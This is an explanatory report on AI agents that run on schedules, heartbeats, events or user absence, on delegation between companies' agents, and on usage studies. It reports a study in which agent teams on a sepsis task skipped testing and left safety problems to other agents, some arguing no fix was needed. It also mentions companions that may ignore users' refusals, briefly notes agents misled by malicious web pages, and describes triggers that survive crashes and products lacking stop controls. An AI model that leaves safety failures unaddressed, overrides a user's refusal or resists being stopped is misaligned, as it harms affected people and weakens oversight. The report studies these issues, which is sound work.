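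Google launched A2A in April 2025, and its first stable version came out in March 2026. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). To use A2A, a company publishes an "agent card" that describes what its agent can do and how to reach it. Other agents can read the card and delegate a task without a person arranging the handover. Huawei uses A2A so that Celia, the assistant in its operating system, can pass long tasks to agents inside apps.

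Suppose a shop owner asks her agent to reorder paper bags. It places the order with the supplier's agent, which sends a delivery request to a courier's agent. The courier's system can check some things about the caller. A2A now supports signed cards, which the system can use to verify the identity of the supplier's agent. If the courier offers its booking system through MCP instead, each call carries the name and version of the calling software, according to the project's July announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The call may also include credentials showing that the supplier has an account.

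The courier can't tell from any of this whether a person asked for the bags. The booking would look the same whether the shop owner had typed a request, her agent had reordered on a schedule, or a stock counter had fallen below ten. Credentials show that somebody authorised access at some point, perhaps months ago. The supplier's agent could add a note that a customer had requested the order, but the courier would have to trust that the note was true.

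The same limitation affects anyone who tries to measure human-started activity from the receiving end. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a company that sells software for monitoring computer systems, says in the MCP announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. Honeycomb can evidently tell agents from people when a query arrives, but that alone does not show how many of those agents were working on a person's request.

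A receiving system can ask for confirmation. Under the current version of MCP, a tool can respond to a call by asking for more input, such as the user's consent. The calling software then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, which hosts databases, wants to use this before running a query that would delete data. This works if the calling software puts the question to a person, but Supabase could not tell from the answer alone whether a person or a program had supplied it.

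Safeguards on the caller's side may not cover outside tools either. OpenAI's coding agent has a sandbox that limits what commands can touch, but Bolin notes that it covers only the agent's own shell tool. Tools the agent reaches through MCP have to enforce their own limits.

Tracing an action back to its origin is easier within one company. Rémi Louf, chief executive of the AI company dottxt, recommends on his blog, The Typical Set, that each event be stored with a pointer to its cause. Engineers can then trace an unexpected file change back to a Slack message, a schedule or another agent. They can't trace it into another company unless that company keeps similar records and is willing to share them. To trace its own action, the courier would need the supplier's logs, and then the shop owner's.

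Courts may face the same problem. The law student Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules assume a single AI agent, but a primary agent often divides a request among agents from several companies. If the courier delivers ten thousand bags instead of one thousand, each company may be able to show that its agent did what the agent before it asked.

### Who checks the whole result

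Even within one team, agents can each complete their part without any of them checking whether the combined result is safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent that used the same model. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, whose models the study tested.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test set contained 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The goals were to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

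Meeting both goals was impossible, because catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, and a $1,000 average pays for treating only 14 people. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice, and used the single agent's choice as the benchmark. The team had a manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, which could not message one another. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

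With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that balanced readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who has tested a model as a single agent therefore can't assume that a team of agents running the same model will behave similarly.

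Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the agents' records. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing sepsis cases, and to try to fix the problem once they found it. Some agents said the problem was another agent's job, and others argued it didn't need fixing.

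Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis task. After the researchers accounted for differences in testing, discovery and fixing, the advantage fell to 4 points, so these behaviours statistically explain 84% of it. This suggests but does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them. The model that labelled the records also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

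The coders' behaviour was not unreasonable. Each had instructions to complete one part, and an agent that rewrites other people's work without permission can cause harm too. The researchers tried several ways of making somebody responsible for the whole. A "safety lead" was a coder with authority to change any file in order to make the finished system safe. A "safety document" was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team:

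| Arrangement | Sepsis task | Recommender task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Appointing a lead was enough to close the average gap on the sepsis task, but did almost nothing by itself on the recommender task, where the lead and document together closed only about two thirds of the gap. The document seems to work differently from the lead, because it barely changed how often agents tested the sepsis program but apparently made their decisions more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

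The third set of tests used ten consulting assignments, some of them ethically dubious, such as helping a client get around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams again wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, as judged by another model. Adding an independent ethics lead to the teams raised their scores above the single agent's. The gaps were mostly smaller with the other models. Nobody has yet repeated these tests with models from other companies.

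## How schedules, events and heartbeats start agents

A run that starts while everyone is asleep uses the same tool loop as the repair of auth.ts. But the software around the loop also has to detect that there may be work to do, start the agent, and get the result to somebody who didn't ask for it.

### How an always-on agent works

Despite the name, an always-on agent is off most of the time. As Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains, it sleeps until an event arrives, wakes for one run, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. The cycle then repeats indefinitely. Suppose a supplier emails the shop owner at two in the morning to say that Thursday's paper bags will be late:

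1. The email service adds the message to the agent's event inbox, a stored list of things that have happened.
2. A worker, which is a small program that reads the list, picks up the new entry and starts a run.
3. The model receives the email along with notes from earlier runs, including one about a market stall on Friday.
4. The agent goes through the tool loop, checks the stock of bags and drafts an order to another supplier.
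5. The software saves a note about the draft, and the agent goes back to sleep.

The email service could call the agent directly, but Anthropic warns that two events arriving together might then start competing runs, and that a crash might lose an event. An inbox keeps each event, with its status, until the worker has dealt with it. This means events also pile up while an agent is switched off. If the owner stopped the worker on Friday and restarted it on Monday, the agent would start on the weekend's emails unless she cleared those events first.

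*Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day* (Baeke, 2026) describes assistants that run for only a few minutes a day to save money. Between runs, Microsoft's cloud service stores a snapshot of each assistant's disk, so a half-finished spreadsheet is still there when the assistant starts again.

Anthropic lists five parts in the software around the model. Applied to the late delivery, they settle the following:

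| Part | What it settles | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Event inbox | Which outside events can start a run | The supplier's email counts |
| Timers | When the agent wakes without an outside event | It checks for a reply at eight |
| Memory | What one run passes on to the next | There is a market stall on Friday |
| Permissions | What the agent may do without asking | It may draft an order but not place it |
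| Outbox | How and when results reach a person | The owner gets one message at breakfast |

Products differ in whether a scheduled agent keeps its history between runs. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a scheduled agent on the company's hosting service starts a new session each time. Amp's *Right on Schedule* describes a coding agent that continues where it left off, with its whole history. An agent that starts a new session always receives its original instructions. One that continues can build on earlier work, but its instructions can get lost when its history is summarized.

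Permissions matter more than usual when nobody is there to approve an agent's tool calls. Claude Managed Agents can use a customer's password or access key without the model seeing it. The model works with a placeholder, and the service substitutes the real key only when a request goes to an approved web address. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) points out that this protects the key, but an agent misled by a malicious web page could still misuse a tool it has permission to use.

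How much of an agent's activity people notice depends on what it sends. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for team chat channels, can check a dashboard of technical alerts every two hours. Anthropic's *Set up routines* explains that it posts in the channel only if something has changed. If nothing changed all day, it would make twelve checks and post nothing, and a colleague reading the channel could reasonably think it had not run.

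Anthropic attributes the recent revival of always-on agents to newer models being better at picking when to check in with the user and costing less to run. Anthropic sells these models, so its opinion of the first improvement is not neutral. The cost argument is more convincing, because an agent that wakes up repeatedly costs money each time it checks for work, even when there is none. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5.

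### Set times, events, heartbeats and absence

A set time is the simplest standing trigger. ChatGPT has offered scheduled tasks since January 2025. The user writes a prompt and chooses a time, and the model answers it then, whether or not the user is there. The feature seems to have attracted little attention at first. When OpenAI gave scheduled tasks their own page in the app in June 2026, Bonifacic (2026) admitted in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* to never having thought of using them, and suspected that many readers hadn't either.

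Claude Managed Agents lets businesses run agents on a schedule. The Japanese retail and finance group Rakuten uses scheduled agents to turn spreadsheet data into weekly or monthly reports. Ando, a startup, has agents that watch hiring and sales discussions for proposed next steps and follow up when those are due. Tech Times reports that before Anthropic added schedules, companies that wanted a Claude agent to run at three in the morning had to build and maintain their own scheduling software.

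Starting an agent on a schedule was never very hard for a programmer. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (2026), the developer Dan Holloran describes a small computer at home that starts Claude Code five times a day to work on eight software projects. The agent sorts bug reports, repairs failing tests and builds features that Holloran wrote down the night before. It then submits pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody has to accept before they become part of the program. At five runs a day, this one setup starts the agent about 750 times in five months.

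It is hard to say how many of those runs a person started. Holloran wrote the feature descriptions as instructions for the agent, often only hours earlier, so they resemble requests. But if he wrote none, the agent would still run five times a day and find other work. He reviews and merges the pull requests himself, so if he went on holiday, the runs would continue but their proposals would accumulate without changing the finished programs.

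Events are less predictable than schedules because someone else usually causes them. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* describes automations that start the company's coding agent hourly, daily or weekly, when somebody opens an issue (a bug report or suggestion), or when somebody creates or updates a pull request. A developer writes one prompt, such as an instruction to label new issues, and the agent follows it each time. The person who reports a bug may not know that the report will start an agent, although by default only people with permission to change the project can start one this way.

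GitHub also lets developers run automations locally or in the cloud. A local automation runs on the developer's computer and stops when that computer is turned off, while a cloud automation keeps running.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, launched a similar feature in March 2026. Its automations can start after a code change, after a Slack message or on a timer. Cursor estimated at the time that it was running hundreds of automations an hour. Even 300 an hour would be 7,200 a day, enough to show that people were making real use of the feature. But Cursor did not give a count of typed requests for the same period, so the estimate can't be used to calculate what share of agent runs people started themselves.

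OpenClaw offers both heartbeats and exact schedules, and OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* compares them:

| | Schedule | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Exact | Approximate, every 30 minutes by default |
| What the agent has in front of it | A fresh session or a shared one | The full main conversation |
| Entry in the task records | Always | Never |
| Suggested use | Reports and reminders | Checking the inbox and calendar |

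The default interval allows up to 48 heartbeats a day. Not all of them trigger AI activity, because OpenClaw skips a heartbeat when the agent's checklist is empty and postpones it while scheduled work is running. When the agent wakes, it may check the inbox, calendar and notifications in a single turn and decide that none needs attention.

OpenClaw's task list omits heartbeats, as the row about task records shows, so a researcher who relied on it would undercount the runs that nobody requested. An owner who checked the list to find out what had run overnight would see the nine o'clock report, but would have to look in the conversation for any message the agent sent during a heartbeat.

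An agent can also start because its user has gone away, as GenericAgent did in the overnight session described earlier. A small script checks a set of conditions at intervals. When one is met, the script sends the agent a prepared task, and the agent works on it as if somebody had typed it.

People can usually keep an agent from acting by not making requests, but an absence trigger starts the agent when the requests stop. Some AI companions also treat silence as a reason to act. Feng and colleagues found that companions tended to write about their own day while the user was away, and that they could contact the user with no reason other than the relationship. Assistants built from the same mechanisms used the time to continue tasks.

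### When the products appeared

Schedules and other standing triggers started computer programs long before language models existed, but products that let ordinary customers attach an agent to one are recent. The newest in the table is Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that they keep working across a user's apps after the user closes the chat.

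| Date | Release | What can start the work |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | ChatGPT scheduled tasks | A set time |
| March 2026 | Cursor Automations | A timer or an event |
| 2 June 2026 | GitHub Copilot automations | A schedule, an issue or a pull request |
| 9 June 2026 | Schedules in Claude Managed Agents | A set time |
| 29 September 2026 | Dots, for Pro and some business customers | A message, a scheduled check, an event or the agent's own review |
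| 2 December 2026 | Dots, for ChatGPT Plus customers | The same |

Event triggers are older than they look in the table, since several business products already had them by the end of 2025. In 2026, the largest AI companies began offering standing triggers to a much wider group of customers.

Computing costs partly determine how fast that group can grow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the reporter Sabrina Ortiz that Dots was available only to Pro subscribers at first because it needs so much computation. Two months later, OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra charge and credited efficiency improvements (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

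### Why triggers outlast whatever created them

A program can run its own timer, but that timer exists only in the computer's working memory and is lost if the program crashes. Someone who sets up a daily check expects it to run the next day even after a crash, so companies that host agents store schedules separately from the running program.

Cloudflare keeps each agent's schedules in a small database, along with the agent's saved data. At the scheduled time, the platform wakes the agent, loads its data and runs the function named in the schedule. A crash erases unfinished web requests and ordinary timers, but schedules survive both crashes and new releases of the program, so scheduled tasks still run on time.

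Cloudflare's example is an agent that manages a project for weeks or months. Each time the agent starts, its program schedules a daily check of deadlines, with an option that prevents duplicates. This is convenient for the developer but makes the schedule hard to remove. To be sure the check never ran again, somebody would have to delete both the schedule's database entry and the line of the program that creates it. If they deleted only the entry, the program would create it again at the next start, and if they deleted only the line, the existing entry would stay in the database.

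An agent's program can also create triggers during a run. When the project manager orders a video that takes hours to produce, it schedules a check for one minute later and goes to sleep. If the video isn't ready, it schedules another check, and the gaps between checks lengthen to ten minutes. The sample code stops checking when the video service reports success or failure. It sets no maximum number of attempts, so if the service never reported either, the agent would keep waking every ten minutes. Ordinary code runs these checks without calling the model, so counting wake-ups would overstate the amount of AI activity.

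The same method can keep an AI task going. After the project manager finishes one step of its plan, it schedules the next to start immediately. Under the request rule, every step traces back to whoever asked for the plan, but someone who looked only at what started the agent each time would see scheduled starts.

Cloudflare's software can resume a conversation after a crash. If the last saved message is a question that the model had not begun to answer, the agent tries again by default when it restarts. Cloudflare suggests that developers check how old the question is, since a user who had stopped waiting might be surprised by an answer. Crashing an agent on this platform is therefore a poor way to stop it, because much of the software is designed to preserve work through a crash.

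Triggers can outlast people as well as programs. In Claude Tag, a routine keeps running if the person who created it leaves the organisation, but stops if somebody removes that person from the channel where it runs. Anyone in the channel can list, change or switch off the routines, so if somebody thinks to ask for the list, the team is more likely to find a former colleague's Friday summary than if it were in a private account.

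### Agents that choose when to act

With a fixed schedule, a person decides both when the agent runs and what it does. Other arrangements leave one or both of these decisions to the agent:

| Arrangement | Who sets the time | Who chooses the work |
|---|---|---|
| A weekly report at Rakuten | A person | A person |
| An OpenClaw heartbeat | A person, or the default setting | The agent, guided by a checklist |
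| An Amp agent that schedules its own checks | The agent, following a request | A person |
| An OpenClaw "inferred commitment" | The agent | The agent |

Amp's agents can set their own schedules and wake themselves up. In one of the company's examples, a user asks the agent to check a long data job every ten minutes and report when it stalls or finishes. The agent creates the schedule at the user's request, and it has a reason to stop when the job finishes.

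OpenClaw can also follow up on things a user mentions without being asked, using a feature called inferred commitments. For example, if a user mentions a job interview, OpenClaw can record that it should ask about the interview afterwards. The feature is off by default. Once the user enables it, the agent decides which remarks to follow up on and sends the messages during a heartbeat.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) divides proactive work into tasks that an agent finds while handling a request, tasks that an outside event prompts, and tasks that the agent finds by reviewing the situation on its own. It also separates three degrees of intervention: the agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest something for the user to review, or act without confirmation. In an example that combines them, the agent prepares a way to rebook a flight while the user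 sleeps, the user approves it in the morning, and the agent makes the booking.

Their formal model shows what it means for an agent to choose when to act. At step *t*, the agent has a record *c*ₜ of past events, feedback and unfinished work. It uses this to build a picture *z*ₜ of the user and the situation, and then selects an action *a*ₜ:

*z*ₜ = *R*(*c*ₜ)

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *z*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

*R* is the process that builds the picture, and π gives the probability of each possible action. These actions include starting a task, putting it off and doing nothing, so the agent chooses when to act by deciding at each step whether to act now. But the model runs only when there is a step, and the equations do not determine when steps happen. In practice, a heartbeat or an event has to trigger them.

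Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models and agent software in ten simulated scenarios, each lasting seven to ten days. The agents had particular trouble putting off work that competed with what the user was doing. How well an agent did its tasks was only weakly correlated with how well it timed them (0.31) and with whether it intervened as far as the user wanted (0.34). A company that has tested only the quality of its agent's work therefore knows little about whether the agent acts at the right moment.

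A separate study asked 30 people to respond to such scenarios. They often rejected help that competed with their current work but accepted help given while they were inactive, even when the result needed correcting. A single case of an agent going further than they wanted, or not far enough, sharply reduced their trust, even if its work was correct. The sample is small, and people may react differently to real agents with access to their own accounts. Still, the preference for help during inactive periods makes sense, because people generally dislike interruptions. It also gives companies a reason to schedule agents' work for times when users are least likely to notice a mistake.

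When the user isn't working with a Dot, it reads connected apps to look for ways to help, but OpenAI limits this background research to tools that can't change anything. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that Dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester whose Dot noticed, without being asked to look, that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. In Oh and colleagues' terms, the Dot made a suggestion on its own but needed a person before it could act, so the invoice would not have been sent if the tester had ignored the suggestion.

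The reliability of such a limit depends on what enforces it. In the open-source companions and assistants that Feng and colleagues inspected, some limits were written into the program and others into the prompt. A program that counts messages can block a second one after the user has asked to be left alone, whereas a model that is only prompted to respect that wish might misjudge it. Companions more often stored a refusal as part of the relationship's history, where it could influence the next message but not prevent it. Users can't see this difference in conversation. Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so their findings show what the systems permit, not how often a companion ignored a refusal.

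### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the most systematic survey of how commercial agents start and stop. Its researchers chose 30 widely used products from 95 candidates. Among other things, each product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and handle general tasks. The researchers graded each product by the user's role while the agent works. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work, and at levels 2, 3 and 4 the user is a collaborator, a consultant and an approver. At level 5 the user only observes.

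| Type of product | Number | Typical level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business agents, while someone sets them up | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| The same business agents, once in use | 13 | Often 3 to 5 |

These grades do not measure whether an agent needs a human request to start. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, has one of the highest grades because the user can't easily intervene until it finishes, but it starts when somebody types a query. An agent that ran on an hourly schedule and asked for approval before each order would have a lower grade, even though it would start without a request. A buyer who wants to know whether an agent will stop when people stop making requests must check its triggers separately.

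The six event-triggered business products in the Index are Microsoft Copilot Studio, Google Gemini Enterprise, Glean, IBM watsonx, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit. Six is probably too low even for this group of 30. In a separate case study, the researchers describe the same arrangement in HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use for sales and customer service. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an agent triggered by a change in the data can work in the background without approval.

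Twenty of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent. The researchers found no documented stop option for four others, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, even though their agents carry out tasks autonomously. Three of these four can also start on an event, and a stop control matters most for products that can. On some other business platforms, a customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A shop that wanted to halt a faulty email agent on such a platform would also have to stop the agent that tracks its stock.

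The researchers worked from public documents and did not test the products, so a product may have a control that the documents don't describe. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. The Index describes the market on 31 December 2025, before most of the releases in the table of dates, and some of the 30 products have probably changed since.

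To stop an agent, somebody also has to know that it is running. For many of the business products, the researchers could not tell from public documents whether customers can monitor individual runs. Twelve of the 30 products either offered no usage monitoring or only notified customers when they reached a usage limit.

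## What AI companies' own usage records show

AI companies can see more of what agents do than anyone else, because most calls to their models pass through their own servers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published large studies of their usage records. The studies describe in detail what happens after a person types a request, but give much less information about runs that start without one.

### How much work follows a request

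Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code for its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic guesses that new users changed the mix of turns, since the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

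The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that regular users came to trust the agent with more ambitious tasks. But the length of a turn is a rough measure of independence, because faster models and subagents working in parallel finish the same work sooner.

Long turns also make up a larger share of an agent's working time than of its turns. If 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes, the long turn is 0.1% of the turns but nearly 6% of the working time.

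Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions instead of minutes. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person and the agent went back and forth about four times, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average. A small minority of sessions went much further:

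| Average actions per prompt | Share of sessions | Approximate number in 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | About 2% | 8,000 |
| More than 200 | 1 in 270 | 1,500 |
| More than 500 | 1 in 2,300 | 170 |

A long chain of actions doesn't necessarily mean that the person has given up control. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took the most actions per prompt, about 16, when it also made most of the planning decisions. But users whom the model rated as experts at their task also got longer chains, with about 12 actions per prompt compared with about five for novices. An accountant who specifies exactly which rules a script must enforce has less need to step in, so the agent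 can do more before the next prompt.

People are also giving agents larger tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of sampled users with personal accounts who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

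These estimates are rough. On 1,000 programming-contest problems, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the times of the fastest human solvers. Users also need only one large request a month to be counted, so people who use Codex often are more likely to qualify. Still, errors of this kind are unlikely to have produced a twelvefold rise in five months.

The number of requests becomes a poor guide to the amount of AI activity when each request carries more work. The June 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's recurring report on how people use Claude, compared how people produce blog posts and articles in different products. The median conversation in the chat assistant or in Cowork, an agent for office work, took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt, although the tasks were similar. A company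 that moved its blog writing from chat to Claude Code could therefore publish as much as before with over 90% fewer prompts, though a person would still start every post.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

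Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action can redirect the agent by refusing one and has little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

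Few of the interruptions look like emergency stops. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude Code also stops to consult the user, and on complex tasks it did this more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 12% it lacked a password or other access, and in 11% it asked for approval. Anthropic regards such stops as an important kind of oversight, but they only help if somebody is there to answer. An agent that starts on a schedule at night might wait until morning for an answer, or it might have instructions to continue without asking.

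Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic employees intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. That figure doesn't show how many sessions are delayed, but it suggests that a good part of the interactive work would stall if employees stopped replying.

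### Several agents for one person

A person who runs several agents at once can accumulate more than 24 hours of agent work in a day. Johnston and colleagues added up how long each user's Codex agents were active. On 11 June 2026, the median for OpenAI employees was 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours a day, almost 88% more than in early April.

Seventy-one hours in one day could mean three agents running around the clock, or seven agents running for ten hours each. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the study, attributes such totals to several agents working in parallel. The count includes pauses of up to 30 minutes, such as when the agent waits for a program to finish. It omits longer pauses, which usually mean that the agent is waiting for its user. Each turn is counted on the day it began, so if one started late in the evening and ran all night,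 all its hours would be added to the first day.

In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of OpenAI employees ran five or more agents at the same time at least once. Outside the company, 67.4% of Codex users with business accounts and 63.9% of those with personal accounts never ran more than one at a time. The researchers counted any overlap of at least 30 seconds, so an employee who once started five agents in quick succession could count toward the 28.6%.

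OpenAI's employees are not typical office workers, because they know the models well and can use them without limit. Outside OpenAI, 17.3% of people with business accounts who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days had used Codex. Among those with personal accounts, the share was below 1%.

These running times probably leave out most of the work that nobody requested. Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive turns, such as those in a batch script, and credit each user only with the turns that the user initiated. They don't specify how they treat a Codex run that a schedule starts. Their appendices include a label for scheduled and recurring jobs and another for setting up Codex automations, but both labels describe what a request is about. For example, a developer's typed request to repair a nightly backup gets the label for scheduled jobs.

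Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Most of that output presumably goes unread, so a person who types a request to start a run may not follow the rest of it.

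### Tool calls from other companies' agents

Thousands of businesses run agents through Anthropic's public application programming interface (API), which lets their software call a model directly. Some of those agents work without anyone prompting them. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same run, so for its February study it took a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls. Claude assessed each call from its context, including the agent's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point.

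Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. It classified 73% as having a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when there was none. A conversation can contain a person's words without that person directing anything, as when a program has Claude check a customer's message for abuse. So at least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000 in the sample, had no visible human in the loop. A person may still have reviewed the results of some of these calls later, in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic can't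 see.

None of this shows who started the work. A scheduled agent can have a human who approves its actions, and a researcher might type one request and leave the agent alone for an hour, in which case Claude could reasonably classify the later calls as having nobody involved. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. This could be because more of the complex runs started without a request, but it could equally be because people approve fewer steps when there are many, which is one of Anthropic's own explanations.

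The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a share of calls, not runs, so the share of runs that include an irreversible action could be higher. If an agent reads 99 files and then emails a customer, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but the run still includes an irreversible action. Nearly half of the calls in the sample were for software engineering, where agents read many files and can undo most of their changes.

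Anthropic also had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be operating, and for risk, meaning how much harm the action could do if it went wrong. It then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Several of the groups with high autonomy look like the work of standing triggers:

| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the health of a system during heartbeats | 8.0 | 1.1 |
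| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders automatically | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |

The heartbeat group is the clearest evidence in these studies of agents that run without a request each time. It was common enough among Anthropic's customers to pass the minimum size the company sets for privacy reasons. But Anthropic doesn't give the group's share of all calls, so the group can't be used to estimate how common heartbeats are.

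The low risk score for heartbeat checks makes sense, since reading a status page can do little harm. But the score covers only the checks themselves, because each call is grouped by what the agent did. If an agent woke up, found a fault and deployed a repair, the repair might belong in the last row of the table, where the average risk is higher and the average autonomy lower. Anthropic also cautions that the scores are better for comparing actions than as measurements, and that some of the actions may be simulations. It cannot tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place.

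### What "automation" means in the Economic Index

In the September edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2025) classified 77% of business use through the API as "automation". Anthropic uses the word there to describe how much of a task somebody hands over, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work ran without anyone asking for it.

Anthropic counts a conversation as automated when the user gives Claude a task and contributes little or nothing more. It uses the term "augmentation" when the user and Claude work on the task together. An automated conversation can be a plain instruction, such as "translate this document", or a feedback loop in which the user asks for an edited email and then for a more casual version. Both examples begin with a user's request, and the feedback loop contains two.

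The same label would fit a program that sends every new document to Claude with an instruction to translate it, so the 77% is a mixture of typed requests and automatic calls in unknown proportions. A business whose staff typed every instruction could score 100% on this measure. A scheduled agent that started automatically each morning to work through a draft with its owner might not count as automation.

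With data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) also began to track skills, task complexity, Claude's autonomy, its success, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal. Autonomy is the closest of these to measuring who starts the work, but it concerns how much Claude decides during a task. In the June edition, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy on a five-point scale than chat and Cowork conversations. About two thirds of this difference came from people delegating more when they did the same tasks in Claude Code. The difference shrank but remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models, so the product seems to affect how much people delegate, whatever the model.

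### Daily and weekly patterns

Usage follows people's habits, as we would expect if people start most of the work. In the June edition, Anthropic found that personal matters made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and questions about sleep peaked at about 5 a.m. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the United States tax deadline, as on an average day in May, and fell sharply on the 16th.

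For chat, at least, most of the daily and weekly patterns are hard to explain unless a person starts the conversation, as is usually assumed. Few automated programs would have a reason to request recipes at dinner time or advice about insomnia before dawn.

These timing patterns are weaker evidence for agents. Claude Code and the API also showed more personal use at weekends, from a lower starting point, but people set schedules to suit their own days. Requests for news peaked at seven in the morning, but a news briefing scheduled for seven would run at the same time. An agent that answers customers' emails will be busiest when customers write, so its activity would rise and fall with the working day even if nobody at the company typed anything.

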